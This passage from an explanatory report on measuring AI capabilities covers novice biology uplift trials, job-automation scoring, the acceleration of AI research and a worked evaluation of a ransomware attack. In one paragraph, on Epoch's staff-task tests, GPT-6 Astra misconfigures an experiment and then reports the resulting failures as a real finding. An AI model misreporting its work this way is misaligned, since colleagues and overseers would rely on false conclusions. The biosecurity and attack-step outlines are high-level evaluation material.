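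Newer benchmarks use messier problems, and current models have more room to improve on them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records that a real laboratory had at a decision point and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist could often supply a hint that a novice usually couldn't, so the same model may help the biologist much more. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November because benchmarks built from published charts and images may leave out the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results.

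### Novices with AI at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those in the AI group could consult several mid-2025 models. The AI group was 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had been scored on four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

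The models often did better alone than with novices, so S was often below 1. For a task done entirely on a computer, an attacker could use the model's answer directly, which makes the AI-alone score the more relevant measure of risk.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, gives the underlying accuracy as about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, so most answers were wrong even with AI. It also notes that nobody had to do any laboratory work.

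The size of the gain also depends on the unit scored. Suppose a person must judge eight statements correctly to get a question right. If the judgements are independent, someone who is right about 69 percent of statements gets 5 percent of questions right, and someone who is right about 80 percent gets 17 percent. The second person's score is 3.3 times the first's when the evaluator scores questions, but only 1.2 times when the evaluator scores statements.

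The study also had many more questions than people. Ten participants answered all the written sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 with programming experience did the coding tasks. Some had already worked on testing models or writing prompts, so they may have used AI better than most novices would. For one set, the researchers gave participants the published paper describing the key method. Zhang and colleagues think this probably reduced the measured uplift, because participants no longer had to find it.

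### The randomised laboratory trial

Models of the same generation had a much smaller effect in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions from June to August 2025. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use.

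The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Three of them, the core tasks, model the main steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main endpoint, registered before the trial began, was success at all three. The table combines the paper's figures with the rates in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

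| Endpoint | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core task: cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: molecular cloning (assembling DNA) | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

AI didn't help on the main endpoint, but the AI group was ahead on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. It also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

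None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although cell culture comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture is significant, at 80 percent against 63 percent (P = 0.025). An evaluator could report either result for the same task, depending on who counts as a participant. The analysis of all 153 people is more reliable, because AI may have affected who kept attending.

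Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the rates in the table gives about 2.0 percent with AI and 1.2 percent without. Both measured rates were well above these figures, and the measured rate was higher without AI. The product is too low partly because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. It also counts cell culture twice, since participants had to succeed at it before attempting virus production.

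The 5.2 and 6.6 percent are the shares of people who passed three separate tests, so even the main endpoint didn't require anyone to carry out the whole process from start to finish. The researchers supplied the laboratory, its materials and the DNA for virus production, so nobody had to use what they had made in the cloning task. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether novices could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

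The definition of success at each task matters too. After the trial, but before learning who had been in which group, the researchers cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original target because they had supplied too little DNA to make that target realistic.

### What nine completions can show

Four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed all the core tasks. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 percent interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

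Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, equivalent to a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

Smaller trials have even less chance of finding an effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a pilot with ten novices. With five people in each group, four successes in one group and one in the other would still give a one-sided P value of 0.10.

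Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as fivefold, and recruiting enough people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. If the result isn't significant, they recommend following up with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect that large. The laboratory trial does fairly well by this standard, because its interval excludes fivefold uplift on the main endpoint. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't have a very large effect on novices in these conditions, but weak evidence about whether they doubled the completion rate.

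After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core tasks together, it estimates 1.32, which is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model draws on results for single tasks, where the AI group usually did better. With so few completions, the model's estimate may well be closer to the truth than the observed ratio, but it is partly inferred from single tasks and should be reported as such.

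### The dispute over hands-on skill

One explanation for the gap between question scores and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. If this is the main obstacle for novices, question scores overstate the risk. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to show than to describe. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture.

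Evidence from working scientists is similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found AI less helpful in the laboratory than in other parts of research. But many of these scientists presumably already had the hands-on skills, so something else, such as the time experiments take, must also limit how much AI can help.

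In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills, and that these are common. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a synthetic biology competition each year.

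Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills with teachers and equipment, but not whether they can learn them alone. The trial is better evidence about learning alone, and it gives each side some support. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture without any teaching, even though many people had expected that task to depend on tacit knowledge. Only 12 percent succeeded at virus production. The sessions totalled 156 hours, about four working weeks, so these rates could be much higher for someone with a year to practise. The dispute also depends heavily on whether the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills, which the trial didn't test.

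A reanalysis of the cloning task comes closest to separating poor hands-on skill from bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a joint SecureBio and RAND study of the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and the right method for joining them. This step is purely computational, so a good model should be able to do it.

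The original scoring counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of the cloning task, AI group | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

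Of the people who requested materials, 31 failed with a plan that could not have worked, and 17 failed with a workable one. Excluding the first group, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), compared with 21 percent under the original scoring (12 of 56).

If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 32 percent of the whole group would have completed cloning instead of 16 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Virus production would still have limited success on the main endpoint to 18 percent, unless better advice also improved that task.

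A future trial could test the two explanations by giving a third group a correct plan written by an expert. That group's failures would show how much hands-on skill limits novices. If the AI group did worse than this third group, the difference would show how much bad advice or not knowing what to ask also limits them.

### Newer models and the time a trial takes

The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written prompts. These improvements make greater uplift plausible, but only another laboratory trial could measure it.

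Other recent results use easier endpoints. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, though someone would still have to carry out the protocol. AISI's internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. A reader would need the success rate without AI to know how much AI contributed, and that rate can be high even for tasks that experts consider difficult.

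Experts have been poor at predicting such rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the laboratory trial's results came out. The median forecast for completing the core tasks was 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7 percent of the AI group to complete the tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

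They also estimated how a larger effect would change real-world risk. If a new trial found completion rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in the laboratory completion rate would only roughly double the estimated risk. One likely reason is that the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which can happen without any novice using AI.

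Laboratory trials are too slow to repeat for every model. This trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the question sets that developers can run on every model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores. That would require trials of many models, and it would assume that a given rise in scores always produces the same rise in uplift. It would also need a separate prediction for each endpoint, since mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers to questions without detectably raising the share who completed the laboratory tasks.

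METR adds that trials after release make sense only if the developer can still act on the results. A company can strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on an open-weight one.

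## Scoring a role: from occupational tasks to whole jobs in AI research

Economists disagreed about jobs and tasks well before AI evaluators did. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Three years later, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* put the American figure at 9 percent. Both studies defined high risk as a probability above 70 percent, and technology hadn't changed nearly enough in three years to explain the difference.

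### How 47 percent became 9 percent

Frey and Osborne scored occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those marks from nine characteristics in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. These included how much persuasion and finger dexterity an occupation requires. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, such as 98 percent for bookkeeping clerks, and everyone in an occupation received the same probability.

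Arntz and colleagues scored individual workers by the tasks they reported in a survey. They gave each American respondent Frey and Osborne's probability of automation for that person's occupation, estimated how the probability varied with the reported tasks, and used that relationship to predict a new probability for each worker. A bookkeeper who works alone with ledgers could therefore score higher than one who spends the day with clients. This distinction matters because only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

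The second study took its probabilities from the first, so it made no new judgement about what machines can do. But differences between workers may not explain the whole drop, because a regression's predictions vary less than the figures it is fitted to, so fewer of them are extreme. Suppose half of all workers are in occupations at 95 percent and half in occupations at 5 percent. If the reported tasks explain only part of that difference, the predictions might be 65 and 35 percent. The average is still 50 percent, but the share of workers above the 70 percent cutoff has fallen from half to none. An evaluator who reports what share of a role's duties an AI system can do should therefore check whether a different cutoff changes the answer.

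### What a role adds to its tasks

Besides choosing what to do next, an AI researcher has to work with other people, who may need the same computers or know why an idea failed last year. The job also requires remembering details for months, such as that a dataset had a fault in March and that two later results relied on that dataset.

Researchers are also responsible for their errors. If a result turns out to be wrong after colleagues have built on it, the researcher has to notice, tell them and repair the damage. A test that ends when an AI system submits its answer can't measure whether the system would do this. An employer may keep a person in a job because someone has to answer for mistakes, even if an AI system could do all the work. The number of people a company still employs is therefore a poor measure of what its AI can do.

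### One weak task

The economist Michael Kremer described how a single weakness can spoil a whole product in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version of the model, the value of a job's output is

V = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the quality of one task, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). The formula looks like the product rule for workflows, but a low q here reduces the value of the result and doesn't necessarily stop the work.

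Suppose a research project has five tasks: choosing the question, designing the experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the results. A person does each with a quality of 0.95, so V, the product of the five qualities, is 0.77. An AI system does four of them perfectly but chooses questions with a quality of 0.3. Its average quality is 0.86, but its V is 0.30. Raising the weak task to 0.6 would double V but raise the average only to 0.92.

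The same system could greatly increase the output of a person it can't replace. If the person chooses the question and the AI does the rest, V rises to 0.95. If each task used to take a day and the AI's share takes almost no time, the person can also start five projects a week instead of one. Weekly output then rises from 0.77 to 4.75, about six times as much, even though the AI would fail any test of whether it could do the job alone.

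A common reply to the O-ring argument is that employers can reorganise the job around the AI. A company could let the system that is bad at choosing questions try ten of them in cheap pilot studies and keep the best. If each question has an independent 30 percent chance of being good, and the pilots reliably identify good ones, at least one will be good 97 percent of the time, so the weak task hardly limits the project. But reorganisation can be slow. The historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades.

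An AI company can probably change its methods faster than a factory owner could move walls. But some tasks that AI does poorly are too expensive to repeat, such as choosing the design for a training run that will occupy most of the company's computers for months. Evaluators should treat a failure in today's version of a job as evidence about that version. To rule out automation of the work itself, they would also have to consider how a company would divide the work if AI did most of it.

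### Single deliverables and whole projects

Two benchmarks from 2025 use paid work but differ in what they count as one task. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task requires one deliverable, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and comes with the necessary files. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

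The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and small video games. The projects took the original freelancers 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Scored unit | One deliverable | One freelance project |
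| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| A success | Expert prefers the AI's version or calls it a tie | Client would accept the work |
| Best first result (2025) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

By March 2026, OpenAI had reported 83 percent on GDPval for GPT-5.4. The larger unit explains only part of the gap in the first results, between 47.6 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the freelance projects. The freelance projects include far more visual and audio work, which models of that time did badly, and many of the failures were missing or damaged files. To isolate the effect of the unit, someone would have to divide the freelance projects into single deliverables and test those too.

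Neither benchmark scores a role. In both, a person has already decided what needs doing and written the instructions, and the work ends with delivery. GDPval covers only duties that someone could package as a deliverable with its files attached, so a score of 83 percent doesn't mean that AI can do 83 percent of anyone's job.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) measured how much work such benchmarks leave out. It used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to the job families and skills in O\*NET. Together the benchmarks covered 56.5 percent of job families and 85.4 percent of skills, equivalent to 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 skills. A job family appears to count as covered if even one task matches it. GDPval had the widest coverage, with 11 job families.

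Coverage is even narrower when counted by task. Most tasks concern computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6 percent of US employment. Management is 88 percent digital by the study's estimate, so AI agents could in principle do much of it, but only 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples involve it. Dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job, hardly appears in the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also distinguish relevance from representativeness. A task about scheduling a meeting is relevant to a manager's job, but an agent that does it perfectly may still be unable to manage people.

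Evaluators don't always need broad coverage. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP, because AI will affect some fields far more than others. This is a reasonable objection for dangerous capabilities, since a model that can't sell houses may still be able to do AI research. But their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, and an average of about 19 tasks per domain is few for a claim about a profession.

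### One organisation's own work

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, has tested models on the jobs of its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a set of regular tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

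One failure shows what responsibility for errors involves. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader who checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a clear report might have passed it, even though a colleague who relied on the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

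The 65 percent doesn't measure how much of the work AI can take over. Hong and colleagues at Epoch point out that models may have met the easy criteria and missed the hard ones. The team also removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay well below 100 percent even as AI takes over more of the staff's work. Counting the removed tasks would show that progress better.

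The result was the same with newer models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index. Epoch is one small organisation whose own staff wrote the criteria, so the result could be quite different at an accounting firm. It is still among the better evidence on roles, because the people judging the work would have to use it.

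### Asking staff whether AI could replace a colleague

AI companies' thresholds refer to replacing research staff or to the overall pace of progress. Asking staff is a quick way to get evidence on replacement. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its research staff about Claude Opus 4.6 and reported that none thought it could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report that relied on this survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model.

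Fifteen people saying no is weak evidence even if they all judge well. If a tenth of the research staff thought that the model could replace a junior colleague, a random group of 15 would all say no 21 percent of the time. A larger survey would fix that, but it wouldn't improve the respondents' judgement. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging how the tools affect their speed.

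Estimates of personal productivity do not measure replacement either. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls a fourfold speedup of labour very unlikely and gives a guess of about 1.55 times. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by November Anthropic staff were informally reporting about twelvefold gains from internal models.

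Such estimates are hard to interpret because people change what they do when a tool makes some tasks easier. A researcher who now makes 20 charts a day instead of two may be ten times faster at charts, but might need only three of them. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, analyses a similar problem with code output. If half of a researcher's time goes on other work that has to accompany the code, even instant coding can only double the output. A team that produces eight times as much code must be doing less of that other work for each piece of code, perhaps because it tests many more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

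### The share of work that AI leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This estimate comes closer to measuring a role than any benchmark score does, because it covers the work the company actually does. But it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which could have overstated how much Claude led. Having the people who did the work rate a sample of it would help check those ratings.

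AI's share of the work also depends on what counts as work. Suppose a company's researchers finish 100 projects a year, and AI then leads 35 small projects that nobody would otherwise have done. AI's share is 35 out of 135, or 26 percent, although the researchers still finish as many projects as before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The rise since February has been fast, but companies tend to hand over the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the work could take much longer than the first and, under the O-ring model, could also matter more.

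### How fast the models are improving

METR measured the pace of progress directly in its November assessment. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

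The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Leaving out unreleased models also weakens the case for an acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could fit an unchanged trend with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Outsiders who can't see a company's internal models could therefore miss an acceleration for months.

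METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Models could be improving twice as fast at those tasks but more slowly at choosing research questions.

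Small differences in wording can matter when an estimate is close to a threshold. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

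### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress, as Cotra explains with a simple model. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each normally contributes half, and better methods start to arrive m times as fast while compute grows as before, the overall pace is

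(1 + m) / 2

so doubling it requires m = 3. But new methods also depend on experiments, which need compute of their own. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour speeds up, by a factor of L, then m = √L. Tripling the rate of new methods therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for doubling progress is about four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This means each researcher getting through ten days' work in a day, which is more than a company would gain by hiring nine extra people for each one.

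The twelvefold gains that staff report would give a pace of 2.2 in this model, close to METR's 1.9. The agreement is encouraging, but the model could have fitted almost any result with a different assumption about how much labour matters. If labour matters half as much as experiments, so that m = L^(1/3), the same twelvefold gain gives a pace of 1.6. If it matters twice as much as experiments, the pace is 3.1. These two figures span most of the range METR considered possible. Redwood Research used a different model to estimate that a fourfold labour speedup would make progress 1.75 times as fast. The simple model here gives 1.5 for the same speedup.

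### Why the three measures can disagree

The share of work that AI leads can't explain the acceleration by itself. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, researchers would get through their work only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), far below the four to nine times in Cotra's estimate. Claude must also be making people much faster at the work they still lead, unless Cotra's estimate is too high or the work Claude leads is unusually important.

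| Measure | Anthropic's result in 2026 | What could change it while the other two stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of staff | None of 16 surveyed expected it soon (Opus 4.6) | AI learns the last essential duty of a job |
| Share of work led by AI | 26% in August | AI leads small extra projects |
| Pace of progress | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | People find a better training method |

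AI can speed up progress without anyone losing a job. METR judged that AI was causing most of the acceleration, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Conversely, a company could replace every researcher with an AI system that works at the same speed and makes the same choices. This would automate the role completely, but the company's models would improve no faster than before.

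Rapid progress leaves less time to find and fix problems in each model, whoever does the research. Replacing the staff creates a different danger, because it removes people who might notice that something is wrong or refuse to continue. An evaluator concerned about oversight should therefore record how much of the work a person still checks, which none of the three measures captures.

### Testing a role more directly

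An evaluator with access to a company could give an AI system a junior researcher's position for a month, with the same messages, meeting notes and computing budget, and no list of tasks. A supervisor would log every correction and every decision that a person had to make for it. The evaluator would compare the system with a new employee in a similar position, since new employees also need help. The main measure would be the human time needed for each piece of finished work that the team later used. A month is too short to test long memory properly, so some of the work should depend on events from before the trial. The evaluator should also check a few months later whether the results held up.

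To measure acceleration, the company could randomly choose some projects to run without AI. This is expensive, and staff may leave out the projects they least want to do without AI, which would make the effect look too small. The experiment would also measure the speed of each project separately, so it would miss delays that appear only when every team moves faster and needs the same computers.

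## Writing the finding: a worked case and the checks a reader should make

After the tests, someone has to summarize the results in a sentence that a manager or regulator can act on. That sentence can mislead even when every number behind it is correct, as an invented record shows.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model, working alone from one employee's computer, could encrypt a small company's files. The evaluators build one undefended practice network and divide the attack into six steps. They test each step 20 times, starting from a state a person prepared. They also let the model attempt the whole attack ten times, restoring the network before each run.

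| Test | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Map the network | 19 of 20 | 0.95 |
| Find a vulnerable machine | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Break into it | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Get an administrator's password | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| Reach the file server | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| Encrypt the files | 14 of 20 | 0.70 |
| Whole attack | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |

### What each number supports

| Result | Sentence it supports | Sentence that goes too far |
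|---|---|---|
| Mean step score: 85% | The model passed 102 of 120 tests of single steps. | The model can do 85% of the attack. |
| Product of the step scores: 37% | If the steps succeed independently and at these rates in a whole run, 37% of runs would succeed. | The model has a 37% chance of completing the attack. |
| Bounds without independence: 10% to 70% | If these rates hold in a whole run, between 10% and 70% of runs would succeed. | The attack will fail at least 30% of the time. |
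| Whole runs: 3 of 10 | The data are consistent with a success rate of about 7% to 65% on this network. | The model can take over 30% of small companies. |
| At least one success in ten attempts: 97% | Ten independent attempts on this network would succeed at least once 97% of the time at the observed rate, and about 50% of the time at the low end of the interval. | A company that faces ten attacks will almost certainly lose its files. |
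| Other duties of an attacker: no result | The evaluators did not test an attacker's whole job. | The model can replace a member of a ransomware gang. |

The mean step score is a poor measure of how often the attack works, because one step that usually fails can stop most runs while the mean stays high.

The sentence about the product overreaches by omitting the two conditions the product depends on, independence and the transport assumption. Ten whole runs are too few to confirm the product, even though their 30 percent success rate is close to 37 percent. A model with a true success rate of 15 percent would succeed at least three times in 18 percent of such ten-run tests, and a model with a true rate of 50 percent would succeed at most three times in 17 percent of them.

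The upper bound of 70 percent is uncertain because it comes from 20 tests of the encryption step, which give a 95 percent interval of 46 to 88 percent. In a whole run, the model might also retry after a failure, which the single tests didn't allow.

The interval for whole runs covers only chance variation on this one network. If the evaluators had made one run on each of ten networks drawn at random from small companies, three successes would give the same interval of 7 to 65 percent, but it would apply to small-company networks in general.

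The claim about ten attacks on one company treats repeated attempts as if they were attempts on different companies. Suppose the model always succeeds against three companies in ten and never against the others. An attacker who tries ten randomly chosen companies once each will succeed at least once 97 percent of the time, but one who tries a single randomly chosen company ten times will succeed 30 percent of the time, because the last nine attempts add nothing.

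The role of ransomware gang members also includes choosing victims, negotiating payments and moving the money, and none of the numbers is evidence about those duties.

### Where the failed runs stopped

The evaluators should also list the step at which each of the seven failed runs ended, because this can change the finding.

Suppose all ten runs reached the last step and seven failed there. Based on the step scores, we would expect only about half the runs to get that far and about 70 percent of those to succeed. At a 70 percent success rate, three or fewer successes in ten tries would happen only 1 percent of the time. The transport assumption has therefore probably failed in both directions, with the model doing better than expected on the early steps and worse on the last. The total came out close to the product only because the two errors nearly cancelled.

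The danger is also different in this case, because a person who could do the encryption would raise the success rate from 30 percent to nearly 100. If the failures had followed the step scores, the same help would have raised it only from 37 to 52 percent.

### The finding, written out

A fair statement of the result might read:

> Working alone from an employee's computer on one undefended practice network, the model encrypted the company's files in 3 of 10 runs (95 percent interval for this network: 7 to 65 percent). The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts on this network would be 97 percent at the observed rate and about 50 percent at the low end of the interval. The evaluators did not test other networks, active defenders or ways of getting in from outside.

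Because the whole runs are more direct evidence, the step scores can go in an appendix. They would matter more if no whole run had succeeded.

Whether ten runs are enough depends on the threshold. If the developer's rules require safeguards once a model has a 50 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, the model needs a success rate of 6.7 percent per attempt. That is almost exactly the low end of the interval, so the developer should treat the threshold as crossed for networks like this one. If the rules instead require a 50 percent chance of success on a single attempt, ten runs are too few to tell whether the model meets it. Nine successes in 30 runs would bring the upper end of the interval just below 50 percent.

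This is still a statement about capability. A full estimate of risk would also depend on how many people would try such an attack, how well companies defend themselves and how much damage a successful attack would do.

### What a report should state

Seven entries are enough for a reader to see how far the evidence reaches. The right-hand column fills them in for the invented record.

| What to state | Entry for the invented record |
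|---|---|
| Claimed unit | A workflow: encrypting a small company's files, starting from one employee's computer |
| Scored unit | Six single steps, and the whole workflow |
| Number of independent environments | One |
| Starting state | Steps: states prepared by a person. Whole runs: an employee's computer on a freshly restored network |
| Help given | A one-sentence goal and standard hacking tools; no human partner |
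| Attempts allowed | One per run; the claim covers ten |
| Assumption linking the test to the claim, with evidence | Small companies' networks are about as easy to attack as this one. No evidence yet |

Reports are most likely to leave out the last entry, and "no evidence yet" is an acceptable answer. The developer can use it to decide what to pay for next, which here is a second network rather than another fifty runs on the first.

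Readers can check some results themselves if the report gives counts as well as percentages. When none of n runs succeeded, and n is more than about 20, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is roughly 3.7/n. "No successes in 50 runs" is therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 7 percent. Readers can also compare the whole-run rate with the bounds from the step scores. If the rate is clearly outside those bounds, the step scores did not carry over to the whole run. A rate inside them is only weak evidence that the scores did carry over when the range is as wide as 10 to 70 percent.

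Two reports on the same model may differ because they used different settings. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort can change its score, and that reports don't always mention the setting. NTI adds that even full reporting can't establish that two methods measure the same thing.

### STREAM

The most detailed published checklist is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. It lists 28 criteria, refined with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

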